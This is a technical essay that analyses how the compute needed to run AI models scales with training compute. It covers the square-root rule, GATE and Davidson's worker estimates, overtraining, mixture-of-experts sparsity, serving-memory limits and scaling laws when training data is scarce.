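| Ten times the estimate for the brain | 10¹⁶ | 10 trillion |
| The estimate for the brain | 10¹⁵ | 100 trillion |

Under the square-root rule, a training run of 10³⁶ FLOP produces a model with 86 quadrillion parameters, and running one worker takes 1,300 times as much computation as the estimate for the brain. A forecaster who keeps that training requirement but assumes 10¹⁶ FLOP/s at runtime needs to explain why so much training would produce so small a model.

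A long horizon could be that reason. The formula gives 10 trillion workers if H is about 25,000 and the other inputs stay the same. At ten tokens per second, a worker takes about 42 minutes to process that many tokens. The two approaches therefore agree if AGI has to learn from tasks of about 40 minutes each, but differ by a factor of 130 if it can learn mostly from predicting the next token.

The disagreement would have a smaller effect on forecasts of economic growth than its size suggests. Even 77 billion workers is more than 20 times the world's labour force of about 3.6 billion, and extra thinking can achieve only so much without more machines and buildings. In Davidson's growth model, unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stayed fixed. Going from 100 billion AGIs to a trillion might therefore fall far short of doubling output.

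### Runtime costs in GATE

*GATE* takes a different approach, in which the runtime cost depends on the task. The model simulates an economy that invests in chips and in research on hardware and software, and divides the resulting effective compute between training and running digital workers, whose output allows more investment. Tasks have an index i that runs from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. With the default settings, a year of human-equivalent work on task i takes:

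> **max(1, training compute the task requires ÷ largest training run)² × 10^(15 + 9i) FLOP**

The second factor is the minimum compute needed to do a task. The low end of the range, 10¹⁵ FLOP a year, is based on reading printed characters, one of the first tasks that computers took over. An early neural network needed up to about a million FLOP per character, and the estimate uses a rate of 20 characters a second. The high end, 10²⁴ FLOP a year, is based on an estimate for the human brain, raised by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient. An H100 chip working at full speed could therefore do the work of 30 million people on the easiest task or about 950 on a task in the middle, but it would take 33 chips to do the work of one person on the hardest.

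The first factor applies when the largest training run is too small for the task. Up to a limit, the economy can make up the difference by spending more compute at runtime. If the run is ten times too small, the work costs 100 times the minimum. (The reviewer of Davidson's report complained that a similar option in the Full Takeoff Model was switched off, although the results were very sensitive to it.)

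With *GATE*'s defaults, AI can do 10% of tasks at the outset, and training compute must grow by about six orders of magnitude before it can do the other 90%. Over the same range of tasks, the minimum runtime compute grows by about eight orders of magnitude. Across tasks, then, runtime compute grows roughly as training compute to the power of 1.4, almost three times the square-root rule's exponent of 0.5.

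The two exponents measure different things, however. The square-root rule gives the compute per token, whereas *GATE* gives the compute for a year's work, which also depends on how many tokens the work takes. The steep rise also depends heavily on the choice of end points, a small network for reading characters and the human brain, which have little in common. In *GATE*, a larger training run never raises the compute needed for a given task. That compute falls until the model is good enough, then stays at its minimum.

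The economist Ben Golub questioned this in a review for Epoch AI. Golub noted that the largest models generally seem to have the highest prices per token, and asked why running them should take less compute. Perhaps a larger model needs fewer tokens because it solves problems more directly, or perhaps developers charge more for large models to recover the cost of training. Golub wanted an explicit, quantitative argument, and thought explaining how inference costs scale with model size would make *GATE* more persuasive.

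The square-root rule shows how much such an argument would have to explain. If the largest training run is 100 times too small for a task, then according to *GATE* the task takes 10,000 times the minimum runtime compute, and a model with 100 times as much training compute would need only the minimum. But under the square-root rule, each of the larger model's tokens should take ten times as much compute to produce, so the model would have to finish the task with 100,000 times fewer tokens to achieve that saving. Part of the saving may come from elsewhere, since *GATE*'s minimum assumes that developers have used extra training compute to reduce the compute needed to run the model, but a factor of 100,000 is still a lot to explain.

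Epoch AI advises using *GATE* for the broad dynamics of automation and describes its quantitative predictions as much more uncertain and unreliable. That advice seems particularly apt for *GATE*'s worker counts, because its ranges for the two runtime settings each span four orders of magnitude.

### Better algorithms at the same level of capability

The square-root rule describes how runtime cost grows as developers train larger models. Forecasters also need to know how the cost of a given level of capability changes as algorithms improve. In a multi-year forecast, that change can affect the number of workers as much as the runtime exponent does.

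Suppose a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same loss with 100 times less training compute. If the best ratio of tokens to parameters has not changed, the developer will train a model with a tenth of the parameters on a tenth of the text. Each token then takes a tenth as much compute to produce, so the same chips can run ten times as many workers. In general, an algorithm that multiplies effective training compute by x cuts the runtime cost of the same capability by √x. (A developer who kept the physical training compute the same would get a better model with the same runtime cost as before. The C in the square-root rule is physical compute, so a forecaster who uses effective compute instead will overestimate the cost of running future models.)

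The square root in this case depends on the algorithm improving the use of parameters and of text equally. In the Chinchilla formula, let the algorithm make each parameter count as u parameters and each token as v tokens:

> **L = E + A/(uN)^α + B/(vD)^β**

The developer can then reach the old loss with N/u parameters and D/v tokens. Training compute falls by a factor of uv, which is the x that a study of training efficiency would measure, but runtime compute falls only by a factor of u. The same 100-fold improvement in training can therefore have very different effects on the workforce:

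| What the algorithm improves | Parameters | Training tokens | Workers on the same chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from text (u = 1, v = 100) | unchanged | 100 times fewer | unchanged |
| Both equally (u = 10, v = 10) | 10 times fewer | 10 times fewer | 10 times as many |
| Use of parameters (u = 100, v = 1) | 100 times fewer | unchanged | 100 times as many |

*GATE* makes the assumption in the last row. It uses effective FLOP to measure both the compute available for running AI and the compute each task requires, so doubling the quality of software doubles the number of digital workers on any task AI can already do. Davidson's framework likewise represents all algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute per unit of physical compute. If a forecaster applies that increase to running AGIs as well as to training them, the number of AGIs also rises one-for-one.

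The evidence for such rapid progress comes mostly from training. *GATE* cites studies in which the compute needed to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months, which is a 13- to 100-fold improvement over five years. If runtime costs fell just as fast, the same chips would run 13 to 100 times as many workers of a given ability. If runtime costs fell only as the square root of training compute, the chips would run about four to ten times as many. The true figure could be higher than the square root suggests, because some improvements lower the cost of running a model without lowering the cost of training it. Finnveden gives the example of using less precise numbers, which does less harm at runtime than in training.

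For AGI, the choice could determine whether the training cluster can replace the human workforce. Davidson's 10³⁶ FLOP assumes the algorithms of 2020. Suppose better algorithms reduce this by a factor of 10,000, the default limit for software progress in *GATE*. Training then takes 10³² physical FLOP, and the training cluster is 10,000 times smaller. If runtime costs are also 10,000 times lower, the cluster can still run 77 billion AI workers. If they are only 100 times lower, it can run 770 million, fewer than the number of people who now have or want a job, so the developer would need chips from outside the cluster to replace them all.

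Both calculations treat better software as a fixed multiplier, whatever the size of the training run. The reviewer of Davidson's report doubted this, citing a comparison between transformers, the design behind today's language models, and an older design called the LSTM. The scaling laws fitted to the two designs imply that the transformer's advantage grows with training compute. If those laws continued to hold at larger scales, an LSTM would need about ten times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 1,400 times as much to match one trained with 10³⁶. If the gain came equally from needing fewer parameters and less training text, the transformer would take about 3 times less compute to run at the smaller scale and about 37 times less at the larger. Forecasters who measure software progress on today's models could then overestimate the cost of running much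 larger ones, though one comparison between two designs is weak evidence for an extrapolation over 12 orders of magnitude.

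## Training smaller models for longer

The square-root rule assumes that a developer picks the model with the lowest loss for its training budget. A developer that expects to serve trillions of tokens can use less compute overall by training a smaller model on more text until it is as good as the larger one. This is because extra training text adds compute only once, while an extra parameter adds compute in training and again for every token the model later reads or writes. Training a model on more tokens per parameter than is Chinchilla-optimal is called overtraining, though it doesn't make the model worse.

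### Adding the cost of serving

If a model will process S tokens for its users before the developer retires it, training and serving together take:

> **lifetime compute = 6ND + 2NS**

In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024, first posted in 2023), Sardana, Portes and colleagues looked for the N and D that minimise this sum for a given loss. They assumed that the developer can estimate S before training, and that models of equal quality receive the same number of requests, whatever their size.

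The condition for the minimum follows from comparing two small changes. Adding 1% to the training text raises the training cost by 1%. Adding 1% to the parameters raises both the training cost and the serving cost by 1%. At the cheapest combination, both changes must lower the loss by the same amount per FLOP, so the parameters have to do more for the loss than the text does:

> **(αA/N^α) ÷ (βB/D^β) = 1 + R**, where R = 2NS/6ND = S/3D

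R is the serving compute divided by the training compute. With no serving, R is zero and the condition is the same as Chinchilla's. Sardana and colleagues proved that no general formula gives N and D directly, so they solved for N and D numerically.

In one of their examples, a developer wants the quality of a Chinchilla-optimal model with 30 billion parameters and expects to serve 10¹³ tokens. The best choice is a model with 13.6 billion parameters trained on 2.84 times as much text:

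| | 30 billion parameters | 13.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 1.56 trillion | 4.43 trillion |
| Training FLOP | 2.8 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10²³ |
| Serving FLOP | 6.0 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ |
| Total FLOP | 8.8 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²³ |

Training costs 29% more and serving 55% less, so the total cost falls by 28%. R is now 0.75, so 1% more parameters would lower the loss 1.75 times as much as 1% more text. The saving depends on heavy use. If the model has to match the quality of a 7-billion-parameter model but serves only 10¹¹ tokens, the best model still has 6 billion parameters.

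These figures use the original Chinchilla coefficients, which put the 30-billion-parameter model at 52 training tokens per parameter. With the corrected coefficients from Besiroglu and colleagues, that model would need only about 580 billion tokens, and serving would make up more of the total. The best replacement would then have about 12 billion parameters, be trained on 4.2 times as much text, and save 43%.

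Counting FLOP probably understates the case for small models. Sardana and colleagues also minimised cost in dollars, assuming that chips reach 50% utilisation in training but only 1% when generating text. For 2 trillion served tokens, a Chinchilla-style model with 70 billion parameters uses 1.3% more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one. The 1% figure is low for a busy service that handles many requests together. The condition above also holds for dollars if R is the ratio of serving cost to training cost.

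### How far text can replace parameters

The loss law also gives the price of shrinking a model. With the corrected exponents, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, the size penalty of a Chinchilla-optimal model makes up 51% of the loss that a larger model and more text could remove, and the text penalty makes up 49%. Halving the model multiplies the size penalty by 2^0.348, or 1.27, which takes it from 51% to 65%. For the same total, the text penalty must fall from 49% to 35%, and this takes 2.5 times as much text. Half the parameters and 2.5 times the text come to 1.26 times the training compute. For a model k times the optimal size, the multiplier is:

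> **k × [1 − (β/α)(k^(−α) − 1)]^(−1/β)**

de Vries, in *Go smol or go home* (2023), did this calculation with the original coefficients and found that a model half the optimal size needs 20% more training compute and one a quarter of the size needs 188% more. The corrected coefficients make very small models more expensive:

| Model size compared with the optimum | Training text | Tokens per parameter | Training compute | Training compute, original coefficients |
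|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.4 times | 37 | 1.03 times | 1.03 times |
| 50% | 2.5 times | 100 | 1.26 times | 1.2 times |
| 25% | 18 times | 1,400 | 4.5 times | 2.9 times |
| 20% | 71 times | 7,100 | 14 times | 5.3 times |

Counting both training and inference, the half-size model uses less compute than the full-size model once the developer has served about 1.6 times as many tokens as the full-size model would have trained on. For a quarter-size model to use less than the half-size one, that ratio has to reach about 39.

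Below a certain size, a model can't reach the developer's target loss with any amount of text, because the size penalty alone exceeds that target. This limit is k = (β/(α+β))^(1/α), which is 15% of the optimal size with the corrected coefficients and 10% with the original ones. De Vries put the "critical model size" higher, at around 30%, but used the term for a region of diminishing returns where training compute has doubled, not for a hard limit.

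The formula for the multiplier does not include training compute, so a half-size model needs the same 26% of extra compute whether the training run is small or large.

### Whether the loss law holds for overtrained models

The runs behind the Chinchilla law rarely went beyond about 100 tokens per parameter, so the lower rows of the table are extrapolations. Sardana and colleagues tested them by training 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters. Only the smallest model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter, while the next two in size stopped at 1,000 and 500. More training text kept lowering the loss throughout this range. Average scores on a broad set of benchmarks rose as loss fell, which is some evidence against de Vries's concern that a small model might match a larger one's loss without matching its abilities.

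When Sardana and colleagues fitted the loss law only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the longer runs would gain from their extra text. Even a fit to all 47 runs described the longest runs of the smallest model poorly. The fitted exponents also changed a lot as they added longer runs, with α rising from 0.08 to 0.18. Very small models therefore probably need more training compute to reach a given loss than the law implies.

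A scaling law fitted to a narrow range of tokens-per-parameter ratios may be unreliable. If every run uses the same ratio, N and D rise together, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed to the improvement. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) proved this for four kinds of scaling law. In its experiments with models of 5 to 77 million parameters, fits to runs with varied ratios predicted new results better in 97.3% of comparisons.

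Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, trained 104 models on three collections of web text, with 5 to 640 tokens per parameter. They fitted a scaling law to five small runs, four at 20 tokens per parameter and one at 320. It predicted the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens to within 0.7%, although that run took 300 times as much compute as the five together. An error of 0.7% is small for predicting a model's quality but too large for finding the best model size, since loss barely changes near the optimum.

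Gadre and colleagues assumed that α and β are equal and rewrote the Chinchilla law in terms of training compute and the tokens-per-parameter ratio M:

> **L = E + (a₁M^(α/2) + a₂M^(−α/2)) × C^(−α/2)**

Here a₁ and a₂ are constants. Changing M changes the bracketed term but not the exponent of C. On a logarithmic plot of removable loss against compute, the lines for different ratios should therefore be parallel, and in the experiments they were. Sardana and colleagues also found nearly parallel lines for ratios from 20 to 500.

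### A lower line or a flatter one

For forecasting running costs, whether developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters constant matters more than how much they overtrain. For any constant ratio M, F is 2·√(C/6M). If developers always use ten times the Chinchilla ratio, F is about 3.2 times lower at every scale but still grows as the square root of C, so a forecast that starts from an existing overtrained model needs no correction.

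The exponent changes only if the degree of overtraining changes with scale. Suppose M grows as C^g. Then:

> **F ∝ √(C/C^g) = C^((1−g)/2)**, so the runtime exponent is **a = (1 − g)/2**

The table applies this to a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, starting from 100 tokens per parameter:

| g | Runtime exponent | Tokens per parameter at the end | Growth in F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 100 | 100 times |
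| 0.1 | 0.45 | 250 | 63 times |
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 1,000 | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| 1 | 0 | 1 million | none |

A high value of g cannot last. According to the loss law, a model with 10,000 tokens per parameter takes about 18 times as much training compute as a Chinchilla-optimal model of the same quality. Training such a model makes sense only if serving it costs about eight times as much as training it. Researchers have tested nothing close to a million tokens per parameter.

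A short run of high g can reflect a one-time change rather than a lasting trend. When a developer that has ignored serving costs begins to count them, it moves from the Chinchilla line to a lower one, and during the move training compute can grow while model size stays the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gives inference demand as the reason for the step from Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B. Meta kept the model size the same but went from almost 30 training tokens per parameter to over 200, according to *How Long Should You Train Your Language Model?* by Sardana, Portes and Doubov. A curve through those two models has an exponent of zero. Growth could return to the square root once the move is complete, and extending the flat stretch would then project models that are much too small.

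### What economics predicts for g

The condition for the cheapest model ties overtraining to R, the ratio of serving cost to training cost. If α and β are both about 0.36, it becomes:

> **D/N ≈ 20 × (1 + R)^2.8**

With equal spending on training and serving, the best ratio is about 140 tokens per parameter, seven times Chinchilla's, and F is about 2.6 times lower than the original rule implies. If R stays constant as training runs grow, the best ratio does too, and g is zero. (If α and β differ, a constant R still leaves the runtime exponent at β/(α+β), the same as without serving.) Overtraining increases with scale only if R does, and because R = S/3D when measured in FLOP, that requires served tokens to grow faster than training tokens.

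Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives a reason to expect R to stay near 1. Developers can trade training compute for inference compute by methods such as overtraining and drawing repeated answers from a model. A 2023 survey of these methods by Villalobos and Atkinson suggested that increasing one kind of compute tenfold typically reduces the other by somewhat less than a factor of ten. Suppose the reduction is a full factor of ten, and a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference. Using 10 units for each would give users the same performance with a total of 20 units instead of 101. If x orders of magnitude of training compute replace y orders of magnitude of inference compute, total compute is lowest when y/(x+y) of it goes to training. At that optimum, one kind of compute would be ten or more times the other only if x and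 y differed by at least a factor of ten.

As a rough check, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI was then generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. A leading model was trained on the order of 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes three times as much compute as generating one, so training the model and generating tokens for a year took similar amounts of compute.

As Epoch AI acknowledges, the argument holds only while developers can still trade training compute for serving compute. Overtraining alone becomes a less effective way to do this as the model shrinks. Making a Chinchilla-optimal model slightly smaller requires almost no extra training compute. At seven times the Chinchilla ratio of training tokens to parameters, making the model 1% smaller requires about 1% more training compute. Beyond that, each further reduction adds more training compute than it saves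 in serving, unless serving already uses much more compute than training. If a developer uses equal compute for both and demand for a model of the same quality then rises 100-fold, serving the existing model would use 100 times as much compute as training it did. Retraining a smaller model for longer could reduce that to about six times, but would not make the two equal again.

So R may drift, and the runtime exponent is sensitive to this. If R went from 1 to 2 during a 10,000-fold increase in training compute, F would grow 57-fold instead of 100-fold, an exponent of 0.44. If R went from 1 to 10, F would grow only about ninefold, an exponent of 0.24. The second case ends at more than 16,000 tokens per parameter, where the loss law probably overstates how well small models perform, so the real exponent would be higher.

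In a 2026 lecture on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the chip designer Reiner Pope also assumed equal spending, in his case on pretraining, reinforcement learning (training on the model's own attempts at tasks) and serving, and he estimated much more overtraining. He guessed that a leading model serves about 50 million tokens per second for two months, or roughly 200 trillion tokens, and that it is pretrained on about as many. With a guess of 100 billion active parameters, the ratio of training tokens to parameters is about 100 times the Chinchilla ratio.

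These guesses do not fit the loss law very well. At 100 times the Chinchilla ratio, making the model 1% smaller takes about 4% more training compute, which is worthwhile only if using the model takes four times as much compute as pretraining it. Even if reinforcement learning counts as use, Pope's equal split makes R only 2, which puts the best ratio at about 20 times Chinchilla's. Either developers overtrain more than the law recommends, or one of the guesses is off. Pope called the exercise guesswork and was also describing sparse models, for which Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter may not be the right baseline.

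*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) lets demand depend on model quality. It models a monopolist that chooses the number of parameters n, the training tokens d and the tokens sold t. Better models command higher prices, with constant or diminishing returns to quality, and the firm buys compute at E FLOP per dollar. Under these assumptions, the most profitable model size grows at most roughly in proportion to E, with an upper bound between E^1 and E^1.43 for the more generous demand curves. If model size grows exactly in proportion to E and a dollar buys ten times as many FLOP, the firm trains a model ten times larger on ten times the text, which takes 100 times the FLOP and costs ten times as much.

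Model size thus grows as the square root of training compute, but this is an assumption Hao and Merrill built into their model, not a finding. They define quality as the smaller of two quantities, one that depends on parameters and one that depends on text, and give both the same exponent. Extra text without extra parameters then adds nothing, so a firm in this model never overtrains. They justify the simplification by noting that parameters and text are also complements in the Chinchilla law. But they are imperfect complements there, which is why overtraining exists.

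The demand side of the theory is more informative about g. Tokens sold can grow at most in proportion to quality, which grows as about n^0.3, while training text grows in proportion to n, so serving takes up a shrinking share of total compute. If such a firm faced the Chinchilla law instead, it would overtrain less as it scaled up, which makes g negative and the runtime exponent slightly higher than 0.5. This result depends on a market of fixed size. Hao and Merrill leave out competition, and their demand curve doesn't account for new users who come for reasons other than quality, or for products that use many more tokens per task.

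Repeated attempts at a task can push g the other way. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fix the inference compute for each query, so a smaller model gets more attempts. They add a fourth term to the Chinchilla law, a penalty that falls as the number of attempts rises and so grows with model size. Even with unlimited training text, there is then a best size, beyond which the loss from fewer attempts outweighs the gain from more parameters. As training compute increases, the model approaches that size and stops growing, so g tends to 1 and the runtime exponent to zero. To keep the exponent at 0.5, the inference compute per query would have to grow faster than the model.

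In their experiments, overtrained models beat Chinchilla-optimal ones on all eight tasks at equal training and inference budgets. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a model with 37 million parameters succeeded 49.9% of the time, compared with 27.3% for one with 455 million. The small model had about 27 attempts and the large one about two, and one correct attempt counted as success. That scoring suits work where a computer can check the answers, such as code with tests, but it overstates the value of small models when a person has to pick out the right answer. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the predicted ceiling on model size is an extrapolation from very small models.

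## Sparse models and the shortage of training data

Hoffmann and colleagues got their ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter from dense models trained on plentiful text. Many developers now build sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the largest training runs may soon need more text than exists. For a given training budget, sparsity makes the best model cheaper to run, while a shortage of text makes it more expensive.

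### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

The usual sparse design is the mixture of experts. A language model is a stack of layers, and in a dense model each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, in place of the single one. A token passes through it in four steps:

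1. Attention works as in a dense model, with all its parameters, and produces a list of numbers that represents the token.
2. A small component called the router multiplies this list by parameters of its own to give every expert a score.
3. The few experts with the highest scores process the token. The others do no arithmetic, but their parameters stay in memory because the next token may need them.
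4. The layer combines the outputs of the chosen experts and passes the result to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

Developers train the router along with the experts. They usually add a penalty to the loss when the router sends too many tokens to the same few experts, because the others would then learn little.

Suppose a model has 64 experts in each layer and uses eight of them for each token. If the experts have 640 billion parameters in all and the rest of the model has 20 billion, then 80 + 20 = 100 billion parameters are active for each token. The model's sparsity ratio, its total parameters divided by its active parameters, is 660 / 100 = 6.6. MAI-Thinking-1 from Microsoft AI (2026) has 35 billion active parameters out of a trillion, a ratio of about 29.

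The compute needed to train and run a sparse model depends on its active parameters, so the invented model takes as much compute per token as a dense model with 100 billion parameters. The equation C = 6ND therefore still holds if N stands for active parameters, although sparsity changes which N is best. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared this equation with a detailed count of every operation and found that the two agreed closely at all levels of sparsity, and more closely for larger models.

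### What sparsity does to the best model size

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, trained models in which between 0% and 98% of the experts were inactive for any one token, with training budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOP. At every budget, sparser models reached a lower loss. As sparsity increased, the best total number of parameters rose and the best number of active parameters fell. Inactive experts let a model store more without adding arithmetic, so a developer can activate fewer parameters and use the saved compute to train on more text.

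As with overtraining, F is 2·√(C/6r), where r is the tokens-per-parameter ratio. If sparsity makes the best ratio m times higher, F falls by a factor of √m at the same training compute. F still grows as the square root of C as long as the sparsity ratio, and therefore r, stays the same across models.

The analyst Vladimir Nesov has based a series of forecasts on this study. In a 2025 essay, *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov reads it as showing that the best number of tokens per active parameter is about three times that of a dense model at a sparsity ratio of 8, and about six times at a ratio of around 30. Nesov has since added that sparsity reduces the training compute needed by the same factors. On these figures, a sparse model with a ratio of 8 would match a dense model's loss with a third of the training compute and three times the tokens per active parameter, so it would use √(3 × 3) = 3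 times less compute per generated token. At a ratio of 30, it would use six times less.

Nesov took these multipliers from the paper's charts, as its text gives neither. One check is to solve the formula that Abnar and colleagues fitted to their runs:

> **L = e + a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ·N^γ)**

Here N is total parameters and S is the share of experts that are inactive. Treating 1 − S as the active share of all parameters, as the paper suggests for a rough estimate, and finding the N with the lowest loss gives smaller multipliers for the tokens-per-parameter ratio than Nesov's:

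| Sparsity ratio | Nesov's reading | Formula at 10²⁰ FLOP | Formula at 10²¹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 (F 1.7 times lower) | 2.4 (1.6 times) | 1.8 (1.3 times) |
| 30 | 6 (F 2.4 times lower) | 3.3 (1.8 times) | 2.1 (1.4 times) |

When the sparse model has to match a dense one trained with 10²¹ FLOP, the gain in training compute is larger than Nesov's, at about 4.5 times for a ratio of 8 and 8.5 times for a ratio of 30. So the paper supports the direction and rough size of both effects, but not the neat match between them.

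The study is little help in judging how the multipliers change with scale. In the formula, the multipliers shrink as budgets grow, but Abnar and colleagues report from their charts that the best number of active parameters falls faster with sparsity at larger budgets. The formula explains 99% of the variation in the runs used to fit it but only 68% in the sparsest runs, which Abnar and colleagues held back as a test. Nesov applies the multipliers to budgets over a million times larger than any in the study.

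A lower loss may also overstate what a sparse model can do. On most tests, sparse and dense models with the same loss did about equally well, but the dense models did better on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that such tasks benefit from more arithmetic per token. In a separate experiment, they tested existing models on school mathematics problems. A sparse model gained more from each extra word of written reasoning than they would have expected from a dense model with the same number of active parameters. If this holds generally, a sparse model could make up the difference by writing longer answers, but that would use up some of the saving.

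Later work also found that sparser models are better if FLOP are the only constraint. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, fitted a new law at Amazon to models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. For a fixed number of FLOP, the loss kept falling up to the highest sparsity in their data. In one example, at 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, that was a sparsity ratio of about 67.

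But real chips do not process very sparse models at full speed. They have to send tokens back and forth between the chips that hold the chosen experts, and they work less efficiently on many small experts than on a few large ones. In five days on four servers of Nvidia B200 chips, models with a sparsity ratio above about 25 could not complete the 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP in the example. With these delays included, the highest available sparsity was no longer the best. Sarkar and colleagues then tested this by training models with up to 250 billion total parameters. When they compared the models at equal chip capacity instead of equal FLOP, the ranking by loss reversed.

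### The memory limit on total parameters

Serving a sparse model takes a lot of memory relative to the arithmetic it does. Each token needs only a few experts, but a company serves many users at once, and their tokens together use nearly all the experts. The chips must therefore hold all the parameters in fast memory and read most of them at every step. Because tokens travel to their experts and back in every layer, the experts should also sit on chips with very fast links between them. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* argues that the memory in one group of linked chips determines how large a flagship model a company can serve efficiently.

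If each parameter takes four bits, or half a byte, and the parameters fill half the memory, leaving the rest for records of the users' texts, then a terabyte of memory holds a trillion parameters. A rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips has 14 terabytes, so it holds 14 trillion.

A larger model can be split across several linked groups in a pipeline, with some of its layers in each, but every token then has to pass through the groups in turn. Nesov calculates how long a pipeline can be before it becomes too slow. Let T be the time a group takes to read its whole memory. In a pipeline of k groups, a token waits for each group to read its parameters, which takes kT/2 in all. It also waits for the records of the requests being processed alongside it, which adds another T/2 however long the pipeline is:

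> **time for one pass ≥ (k + 1)·T/2**

Nesov wants each user to get up to 80 tokens per second and assumes that the model produces three tokens per pass by guessing ahead, so a pass may take at most 37.5 milliseconds. A GB200 rack reads its memory in 24 milliseconds, which allows two racks and about 27 trillion parameters. The later GB300 rack has more of the same kind of memory, 20 terabytes, but its reading speed did not increase in proportion. Reading it all takes 36 milliseconds, which allows only one rack and 20 trillion parameters. Racks of the next generation, Rubin, take 13 milliseconds, so four of them can work in a pipeline and hold 83 trillion parameters.

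A developer cannot take full advantage of sparsity when the resulting model would be too large for the available servers. Nesov estimates that 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a large training run for a 2024 model, called for 530 billion active parameters and 4.2 trillion in total at a sparsity ratio of 8. Servers at the time could run models of only 1.1 to 1.3 trillion total parameters at an acceptable speed. The developer had to train a smaller model, make it less sparse or accept slow and expensive service.

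Abnar and colleagues found that, for a fixed total number of parameters, the best level of sparsity falls as training compute grows. A developer who cannot store more parameters should therefore activate a larger share of them. This means a memory limit makes F rise faster than it otherwise would, until better hardware lifts the limit. Nesov explains the high sparsity of Chinese models in the same way. Their developers can serve about a trillion total parameters but have too little training compute to make good use of a larger active share.

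### What to do when the text runs out

Sparse models use up the supply of text sooner because they need more training tokens per active parameter. Nesov starts from a ratio of about 40 tokens per parameter for dense models, which Meta measured for Llama 3, and estimates 120 at a sparsity ratio of 8 and 240 at a ratio of 30. At 240 tokens per active parameter, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP needs 400 trillion tokens. *Slowdown After 2028* cites an estimate that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before filtering. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout reported training on 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens.

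*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) lists three options for a developer who runs short of training text before compute: train for more epochs (passes through the same text), train a larger model, or change the regularisation (settings that discourage the model from memorising its training text). Only a larger model raises the cost per token.

Repetition works well at first. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023 that repeated text loses value gradually, so that U unique tokens with R extra passes are worth:

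> **U × [1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))]** fresh tokens

The constant R* sets how quickly repeated text loses its value. With R* = 7.75, a later estimate from other runs, four passes through the same text are worth about 3.5 passes through fresh text, and the total never exceeds 8.75 however many passes are made. In Nesov's summary of the 2023 experiments, up to about five passes were nearly as good as the same amount of new text, and up to 15 were still somewhat useful. Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that a developer short of text should train a smaller model for more passes.

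Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, came to the opposite conclusion. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to a billion parameters, for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. Too many passes made the loss rise, which the earlier formula does not allow, and large models suffered sooner than small ones. They therefore kept the Chinchilla law and added a penalty for overfitting, the tendency of a model to memorise its training text at the expense of new text:

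> **L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ**

Repeated tokens still count as training in the third term, but they also add to the fourth. In the standard runs, δ is about 1.7, so each extra pass does more damage than the last. Among the runs with repeated text, the new law explained 99% of the variation in loss, compared with 58% for the earlier formula.

They then trained the model that each law recommended for the same compute and text. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were as follows. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.)

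| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, counting repeats as new text | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Lovelace and colleagues also found a reason for the disagreement. The 2023 analysis used basic coefficients from the Chinchilla experiments, and these fit its own single-epoch runs poorly. When the coefficients are fitted to those runs instead, the best choice under the 2023 formula is also a larger model trained for fewer epochs.

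How much larger the model should be depends on the training recipe. Weight decay is a form of regularisation that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Raising it to ten times the usual strength cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. With 250 million unique tokens and 10¹⁹ FLOP, the law's optimum is 3 billion parameters and two epochs at the usual strength, but 1 billion parameters and six epochs with strong weight decay. The smaller model was clearly better, with a perplexity of 20.3 against 23.1. A developer who improves regularisation can therefore make up for much of a data shortage by repeating data, and keep the model cheaper to run.

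The law of Bryant and Liu gives a different result, because its overfitting term depends on the size of the model and the amount of unique text but not on the number of epochs. For any fixed body of text, the loss therefore gets worse beyond some model size, even with unlimited compute, so F would eventually stop growing and the runtime exponent would fall to zero. In the law of Lovelace and colleagues, by contrast, a model of any size has no overfitting penalty if it sees its text only once.

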